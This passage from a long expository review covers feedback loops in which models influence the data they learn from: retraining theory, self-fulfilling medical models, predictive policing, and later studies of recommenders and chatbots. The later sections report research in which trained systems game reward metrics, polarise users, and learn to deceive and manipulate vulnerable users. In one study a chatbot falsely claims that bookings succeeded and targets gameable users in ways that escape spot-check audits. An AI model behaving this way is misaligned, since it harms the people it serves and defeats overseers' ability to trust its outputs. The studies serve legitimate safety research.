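If the developers score predictions by their squared error, the average error is lowest when *s* is about 16.7. That model predicts pass rates of 66.7% and 33.3%, but the actual rates are 63.3% and 36.7%. Its average error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333, compared with 0.2344), because its exaggerated predictions push pass rates further from 50%, which makes individual results easier to predict. Minimizing this metric leaves the unprepared students with a lower pass rate than they would have under the stable model, or if the college had shown everyone 50%.

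Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this distinction to separate two ways a model can lower its error: learning, which means fitting people better as they are now, and steering, which means moving people to where the model's errors are smaller. In the example, switching from the stable to the optimal model raises the error on the current students by 0.0017 but lowers it by 0.0028 by changing them. Retraining as defined above responds only to learning, since it takes the latest data as given. A developer who tried many models on live users and kept the most accurate would reward both learning and steering. Researchers have used simulations to study when learning systems begin steering on their own.

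Developers can check whether a model is stable by gathering data under it, fitting a new model and seeing whether the new one does better. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because developers generally cannot tell from data gathered under one model what another would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs even though a better view may exist.

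### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ / β.

Changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε units, so ε measures the model's influence. γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit, so when γ is large, the data determine the best model more precisely. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss and so shift the best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

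When the condition holds, the stable model's parameters are also fairly close to the optimal model's. They differ by at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. When the model only weakly influences the data, ordinary retraining therefore produces a model almost as accurate as the best possible one.

Retraining may never settle if predictions influence outcomes strongly or abruptly. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event happens if its predicted probability is below one half, and not otherwise. Traffic can behave this way if drivers crowd onto any road that an app predicts will be clear. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting a jam and predicting none, and no stable model exists.

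The advising tool can alternate too. In round three, the only untutored students left on the ordinary course are strong ones, and 90% of them pass. If the developers fitted the next version to that term alone, the ordinary course without a tutor would look better than the easier course, which has an 85% pass rate. The tool would send the 400 struggling students back to the ordinary course without a tutor, and the overall pass rate would drop to 71.5% again. Pooling the records from every term would only delay this. After six terms like round three, the pooled pass rate for untutored students on the ordinary course would also exceed 85%.

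The theory assumes a fixed response to each model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption may hold for students' choices in one term, but it is less plausible for habits that users form over years or for a tutoring centre that closes because nobody comes.

### Strong influence and stable signals

A video platform's influence on what people watch may be far too strong to meet the convergence condition. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026), a theoretical paper, shows that retraining can still settle if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt, who also co-wrote both earlier papers, calls that part the stable signal.

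His example is a platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Let *f* be the current prediction for a particular video and *f** its stable signal, which might reflect the quality of the video. Under this model, the average time people actually watch is

*m* = *a f** + *b f*,

where *a* is the strength of the stable signal and *b* is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. The developers choose the next prediction to minimise its squared error plus a penalty of *d* times its own square. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise.

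The average squared error of a prediction *g* equals (*g* − *m*)² plus a constant that *g* does not affect. The developers therefore minimise (*g* − *m*)² + *d g*². Setting the derivative, 2(*g* − *m*) + 2*d g*, to zero gives *g* = *m*/(1 + *d*), and substituting for *m* gives the rule for each round:

*f*(next) = (*a f** + *b f*) / (1 + *d*).

This rule leaves a prediction *f* unchanged when (1 + *d*) *f* = *a f** + *b f*, which gives *f* = *a f** / (1 + *d* − *b*). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by *b*/(1 + *d*), so the predictions converge when *b* lies between −(1 + *d*) and 1 + *d*. A large enough penalty always ensures this.

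Suppose *f** = 1, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.2, so feedback is six times as strong as the stable signal. Suppose also that the first prediction is 5, which is much too high.

| Round | Prediction with no penalty (*d* = 0) | Prediction with *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 7.64 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 36.2 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 229 | 0.72 |

Without the penalty, the inflated first guess earns the video a prominent place, people watch it for longer, and the next prediction is higher still. In practice, the video's length would limit this growth. With the penalty, the prediction settles at 0.67 from any starting point. A second video with *f** = 2 would settle at 1.33, so the final ranking follows the stable signal regardless of any lucky early lead. This suggests that strong feedback need not entrench whatever a system happened to favour first.

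However, the settled predictions are too low. People watch the first video for 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.67, or 1.0, which is 50% more than the model predicts. If a developer removed the penalty to correct this, it would cause the runaway growth shown in the middle column.

The ranking result also depends on feedback being equally strong for every video. Hardt gives a version of the formula in which *b* varies between videos, and in that version a worse video can rank above a better one. If the second video gains little from prominent placement, with *b* = 0.3, it settles at 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. This is below the first video's 0.67, even though the second video's stable signal is twice as strong.

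The proof holds however much the model changes how often each kind of video appears, but it also assumes that the platform keeps showing every kind to someone, so that none disappears from the data. It therefore does not cover the failure that Singh and colleagues describe, in which a system stops showing a recommendation altogether.

Developers can also use Hardt's equations to measure their own influence. With the penalty in place, the first two retrainings change the prediction by −0.87 and −0.69. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying 0.8 by 1 + *d* recovers *b* = 1.2. Two retrainings are enough only if viewers' tastes and their response to the model stay the same in the meantime.

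Even when all of this works, *f** is the stable part of the metric, which may not be the goal. A video may hold people's attention because it is good or because it keeps promising a revelation that never comes, and both effects persist whatever the model predicts. At the college, lenient grading gives the easier course an 85% pass rate regardless of the tool's predictions, so a retraining procedure that filtered out all feedback would still pick up that signal. Hardt's result therefore addresses one source of drift, the system's response to its own influence, but does not address the choice of proxy.

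### Predictions that come true by causing harm

In medicine, a model that stays accurate can be a sign of harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the hospital to use it less. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who do not.

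To see how this affects the model's measured performance, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months whether or not they are treated. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Under the new policy, therefore, 20 more patients die within six months.

Hospitals commonly judge such a model by its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favourable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC rose from 0.60 before the hospital used it to 0.71 afterwards because the two groups' survival rates moved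 further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it to decide on treatment. They prove that this always happens in their setting if the model directs treatment to patients with good predicted outcomes and the treatment harms nobody. When the hospital previously treated everyone and the treatment works for the patients who lose it, the model is harmful as well. The proof does not depend on how accurate the model was on past records, so a hospital cannot rule out this harm by demanding higher accuracy before deployment. In simulations with a range of plausible values, they found that harmful self-fulfilling models did not require extreme treatment effects.

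The other common check is calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. It would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do after deployment.

More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated before and after deployment only if deploying it did not change the outcomes it predicts. This happens when treatment decisions stay the same, or change only for patients whose outcomes the treatment does not affect. They conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions.

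That conclusion is too strong if a treatment has harms that the predicted outcome leaves out, because the theorem shows only that the predicted outcome did not change. Suppose the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

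If a hospital notices the miscalibration and retrains the model, the harm can become harder to find. The retrained model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital still withholds radiotherapy from them, 20% survive, and from then on the predictions are correct. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the model is now performatively stable. Current records no longer include any of these patients who received radiotherapy, so the hospital could learn only from older records that the treatment had doubled their survival rate.

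*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for ECMO, in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to a patient's blood. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might decide not to offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. In the paper's illustration, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, the hospital denies ECMO to such patients and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer offers them the treatment. The percentages are invented, and the paper does not report a hospital where this happened.

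The radiotherapy theorems also assume a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real doctors already vary treatment from patient to patient and may overrule a model. The theorems therefore show that a model can have good discrimination after deployment and still cause harm, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

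### Models that look worse because they work

Feedback can also make a helpful model look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns clinicians when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never drops. The records then show a high predicted risk followed by no event, just as they would for a false alarm.

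The following table sets this case beside the radiotherapy example. The figures are again illustrative, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Radiotherapy model | Blood-pressure warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives treatment under the model | Patients with the best predictions | Patients with the worst predictions |
| Patients with worse predictions | Survival falls from 40% to 20% | Low blood pressure falls from 40% to 20% |
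| Patients with better predictions | Survival stays at 60% | Low blood pressure stays at 10% |
| AUC | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |
| Effect on patients | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer episodes of low blood pressure |

A hospital that kept models with a rising AUC and withdrew those with a falling one would make the wrong choice in both cases. Retraining the blood-pressure model would not help either. The new version would estimate a 20% risk for the same patients, and if clinicians treated only patients above 30%, these patients would no longer be treated. Their risk would return to 40%, and the next version would flag them again, much as the traffic app alternates between predicting a jam and a clear road.

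van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the change in AUC can still be informative when combined with two other facts: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. In the radiotherapy example, patients with good predictions receive the same treatment as before, so their survival has not changed. The two groups can have moved apart only because patients with poor predictions now do worse. But this reasoning relies on the simple setting of the theorems, and a falling AUC in a real hospital could also mean that the model has become outdated. Monitoring methods that allow for treatment try to separate these explanations.

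### An urn model of predictive policing

In the medical examples, every patient's outcome eventually appears in the records, but police officers find some crimes only in the places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when software uses these discoveries to decide where to send the next patrol.

The model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every crime on file in A and a black ball for every crime on file in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer's chance of discovering a crime equals the area's true crime rate, so the model includes no prejudice and no recording errors. The aim is to match each area's share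 of patrols to its share of crime.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting counts and chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The records never show that the areas are alike, because fewer patrols in an area lead to fewer discoveries there.

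If the rates differ even slightly, the urn model eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

However, reaching that limit may take a very long time. In this urn, the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, about 31 billion crimes would have to be recorded in B before it received 90% of the patrols. When the rates are this close, the theorem has little relevance to any real police force. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart, and it can be faster when the software discards old records.

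Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, using data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimates based on a public health survey put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.36 in the second, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first. When each record had a 1% chance of expiring every day, the simulated urn eventually sent all patrols there.

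Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since reports arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, then under Ensign and colleagues' formula B gets about 53.6% of patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, close to its 52.4% share of crime. In the Oakland comparison, the busier area gets about 66%, compared with the correct 61%. These errors are small compared with the runaway result. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols do not affect reporting. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

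A proposed correction discards a larger share of the crimes discovered in areas that get more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the software should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The remaining records then reflect each area's crime rate rather than how often it was patrolled. The correction was tested in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime from the times and places of past incidents. Patrol shares varied wildly from run to run without the correction but fluctuated around the right value with it. The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate in both areas, and it cannot remove bias in whom they choose to stop.

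The urn model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they did, sending more officers to B would lower its crime rate, which might limit the feedback loop.

### The Los Angeles trial

A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides some evidence from real policing. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three divisions of the city's police department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time to spare. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a crime analyst chose them on the others, but officers did not know which had chosen them. The algorithm was the same type of model that Ensign and colleagues simulated, but its inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report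 themselves.

The ethnic make-up of the people arrested barely differed between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, 66% of those arrested on analyst days were Black, compared with 67% on algorithm days. Across the three divisions, Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in ethnic make-up (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not differ significantly either.

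Officers made many more arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days. Arrests rose from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood after adjusting for the number of days, and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions, so the additional arrests seem to be due more to where the algorithm sent officers than to how readily they made arrests there.

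The ethnic comparison inside the boxes is less precise because it is based on only about 500 arrests. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix (p = 0.40), but with so few white people arrested, their test could have missed a moderate difference.

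Also, the trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, so it would have found no difference if both led to biased arrests to the same degree. Brantingham and colleagues say it cannot show whether arrests were biased overall. The trial did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The study of arrests shares two authors with a 2015 report on the same trial's effect on crime. Several of the 2015 report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

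The trial was not designed to detect a runaway loop, so these results do not contradict the urn model. The algorithm used reported crimes, for which the theory predicts only a weak loop, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to systems that use arrests or crimes that police find at their own discretion. Each division also had a mix of algorithm days and analyst days, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected the maps on both kinds of day and not shown up in the comparison. To detect such a loop, researchers would have to assign whole districts to one system or the other for long enough to update the software many times, and measure crime with a source other than police records, such as a survey of residents.

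## Simulations: when learning systems start to influence the people they advise

Researchers use simulations to find out when a learning system begins to steer people, but they also write the rules for how the simulated people respond. If one rule is that people come to like whatever they see, their tastes will change under any recommender, so that change only reflects the researchers' assumption. Researchers can still use the simulation to find out whether the system learns to exploit the rule.

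### When training reveals an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift may be desirable. For example, a good collision alarm changes the accident records it learns from, because drivers who hear it brake in time.

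An incentive to influence is present if changing people or circumstances would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the learning method, given enough data and capacity, would learn to exert that influence more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. Suppose some readers of a news site are easier to predict than others. The recommender then has an incentive to drive away the unpredictable readers, because its accuracy would rise. But an algorithm that never connects its recommendations with who visits next cannot learn this, so the incentive stays hidden.

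Krueger and colleagues built a simple prediction task to test which training methods reveal such an incentive. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each number is zero, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the learner can lower its total expected error by influencing the next step.

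Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and it almost never led learners to exploit this rule. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has smaller errors later, so the algorithm tends to copy it. With large populations, learners often exploited the rule, even though the metric had not changed.

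A second test, in which the learner either cooperates or defects, gave similar results. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. A learner trained only on its current reward should defect, and with ordinary training it did. With the outer loop, learners often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals between selections were short.

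Some learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to accompany high rewards. This is confounding, because the learner's habit affects both its current action and the reward that results from its previous one. The same mistake appeared in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, even without an outer loop. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially arranged starting point.

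A company that compares several recommenders and keeps the one that scores best is selecting in much the same way, so it can reintroduce steering even if each version predicts only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so when a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner gets the benefit. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

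Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. The simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Under its rules, seeing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers returned more often when the top article interested them. In most runs the audience eventually shrank to a single type of reader. The outer loop made accuracy rise faster, but also made the audience and its interests change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60% they caused less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

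Swapping had no clear effect on how much readers changed. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the audience grow different from one another, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next. Real groups of users also differ, which would make the method hard to use outside a laboratory.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. A recommender trained this way on clicks can give up some early clicks if that makes the user click more later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested whether a recommender would learn to do this by polarising people.

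In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward for every click. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The simulation also assumes that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

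With these figures, showing the left-wing user a right-wing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 posts remain, the system still gains clicks overall as long as the right-wing post raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The Q-learning recommender learned this strategy without being programmed to use it. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics, mostly by showing left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed mainly right-wing posts for the second quarter and left-wing posts for the second half. For right-wing users, it did the reverse. It mostly showed centrist users what they already liked, because the simulation gave it no useful way to polarise them. The recommender also used this strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

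A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had received the most clicks per post. Deliberately polarising users therefore brought little extra reward, yet training runs repeatedly arrived at that strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a version of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, but the larger neural-network versions used in industry have no such guarantee and might miss it. The result also depends on the backlash, because the polarising strategy would lose clicks if opposing posts made users more moderate.

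Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied how to tell an unwanted change in preferences from an ordinary one. Engagement data cannot distinguish the two, because a user whose tastes a system has completely changed may click as much as one it has served well.

In their simulation, a preference is an angle, and all users start near 130°. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement there. They also assumed that users adapt their preferences partly to the content they expect to see. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users strongly towards one region. A myopic recommender, which optimised only the next choice, pushed them the same way but less strongly.

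To judge these changes, Carroll and colleagues compare each user's preferences with a reference they consider relatively safe. One reference is the user's initial preferences. Another is how the preferences would have developed if a random recommender had chosen the content, which they call a natural shift. They measure the distance from a reference as

*D* = the sum over all steps of E[*x* · *u* − *x* · *u*(safe)],

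where *x* is the item the user chose, *u* is the user's preferences under the recommender and *u*(safe) is the reference. Each product is the item's value to someone with those preferences. A large *D* means that the user now enjoys items that the same person, without the recommender's influence, would have valued much less.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
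|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with both references in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learner achieved the highest engagement with items that were worthless or worse when judged by either reference. Adding both references to its training objective largely prevented this but lowered engagement by about 30%.

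Neither reference shows that a change is harmful. A user who came to love opera through good recommendations would look as suspicious as one the system had manipulated. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes and suggest using it to flag recommenders for closer investigation. They also chose conditions in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, so the results do not show how often real recommenders do.

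Since a company cannot observe real users' preferences, the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated browsing histories. The model ranked two recommenders correctly but overestimated the worse one's score. For a reinforcement learner trained on the model's simulated users without the safeguards, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true score was 3.36. For the safeguarded version, it estimated 15.15, and the true score was 15.52. A company relying on such a model could therefore choose the better recommender but underestimate how much harm the other would do.

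### Over-optimisation curves and the legal study

Developers often train chatbots to get high scores from a reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective as

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* × KL,

where *r* is the reward model's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from its starting point, and *β* sets the penalty for moving.

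In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton plotted what happens as optimizing against a reward model moves a language model further from its starting point. The reward model's score kept rising, while quality as scored by a second reward model, which stood in for human judges, rose and then fell. The experiment had no simulated user whose preferences could change. Their curves gave researchers a way to measure the turning point described in the theorems about metrics and goals.

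Many developers now also reward chatbots based on the verdicts of other AI models or on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Wang and colleagues argue that these metrics can fail in the same way. An AI judge has blind spots that training can exploit, and a checker that evaluates only the final answer gives a valid proof the same score as a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compression, since one number must stand for many qualities. This is a plausible way to organise the evidence, but they present it as a hypothesis.

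Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an example in *Better Call Reward* where the metric is a fixed formula. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the reply's length and how many citations and legal terms it contained. It ignored whether the reply gave a correct answer, or any answer at all.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7% after training. Almost the entire loss came from a drop in the share of replies with a properly formatted answer, from 90% to 11%. Of the properly formatted answers, 66% were right after training, compared with 56% before. The 66% is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. On a smaller test set, the share of properly formatted answers that were right fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model gave only five such answers.

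Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under their reward. The proof shows the weaker result that two replies with the same citations, legal terms and length get the same reward whether or not they contain an answer. The reward favours non-answers only because some answers are short.

There is also a simpler possibility, which is that many answers are missing because the replies were cut off. The model had to put its answer at the end, and replies were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward for length continued well beyond that limit, and the average reply grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet distinguish this from a learned preference for not answering, but that repeating the test with a higher limit would settle the question.

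Both explanations involve a Goodhart effect, but learned evasiveness would be more worrying than truncated replies, which a developer could easily notice and fix. Unlike the 2022 curves, accuracy in this experiment did not rise at first. It was 50%, 44% and 33% at three checkpoints in the first tenth of training. This is unsurprising because the reward contained no information about correctness. The study reports only one training run.

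### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot companies can also train directly on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. OpenAI used such ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training.

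In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers kept the especially good and bad ratings as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and used them to make liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped improving. Another copy of Llama played the users in three of the four tasks, and GPT-4o-mini did in the other.

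| Task | How the researchers set up the users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | They want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and like replies that support it | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | They dislike hearing about errors and cannot see that the booking failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
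| Advice on a risky action, such as trying smoking | They are undecided, but enjoy the action if they take it and then rate later replies more highly | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | They reveal their views and like agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned its responses to the users' weaknesses, although the weaknesses themselves were assumed. The original chatbot's behaviour had been almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the risky-action conversations, but harmful replies emerged within a few rounds. Larger chatbots from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

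Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that task with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly.

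The researchers had built both the vulnerability and a clue to it into the experiment, but the chatbot learned to use the clue. It could do so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as the two groups differed in some recognisable way. The 2% figure is a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable.

Such targeting would be hard to detect through spot checks. If 2% of users were gameable, an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not help much either, because training on user ratings often left scores unchanged. In the 2% case, scores did not differ from the original chatbot's.

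Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, which had little effect even when they made up 75% of it. But this improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

The second method used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was best across all tasks. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and political tasks, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the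 borderline cases that got through.

All the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Attempts to optimise conversations of up to ten steps did not make the chatbot much more harmful, because training became unstable. Williams and colleagues expect better methods to overcome this, but they have not shown that. The users were also simulated, and real users' ratings might be less consistent or easier to correct. Still, the experiment establishes that ordinary training can lead a chatbot to manipulate users when ratings reward it, even if very few users give such ratings.

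### Competing for an audience

Williams and colleagues specified which harmful replies their users would reward, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did not explicitly tell their simulated audience to prefer falsehoods. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who read pairs of messages and chose one from each pair. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's stated reasons.

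Training usually made the messages more popular, but it also raised the share with harmful content in 18 of 20 comparisons across the two models, two training methods and five kinds of harmful content. This share rose even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Relative increases can make small changes sound large. A 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, for example, was an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches.

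Dishonesty did not consistently rise with popularity. Qwen's sales pitches became hardly any more popular, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. Llama's social media posts became more popular, while disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with one training method and to 6.6% with the other. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from training on choices alone and the rise from training that also used the audience's reasons.

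GPT-4o-mini generated the audience's preferences, so they may reflect that model more than real customers. El and Zou checked this for one model and task, and human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that the gain in appeal carried over to people, but it does not show that the false claims attracted them. The simulated audience responded to each message separately and its personalities stayed fixed, so the study shows a model adapting to an audience but not how an audience changes over time.

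### Belief spirals in a rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead keep the chatbot's sycophancy fixed, with no training, and let the user's beliefs change. They ask whether someone who reasons perfectly could still become convinced of a falsehood.

In the simulation, a claim such as "vaccines are safe" is true, but the user begins with no view on it. Each round, she states an opinion, and she is more likely to state the one she finds more probable. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability *π*, it sends whatever message best supports her stated opinion, even if it must invent the evidence. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces at random. She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising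 probabilities, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

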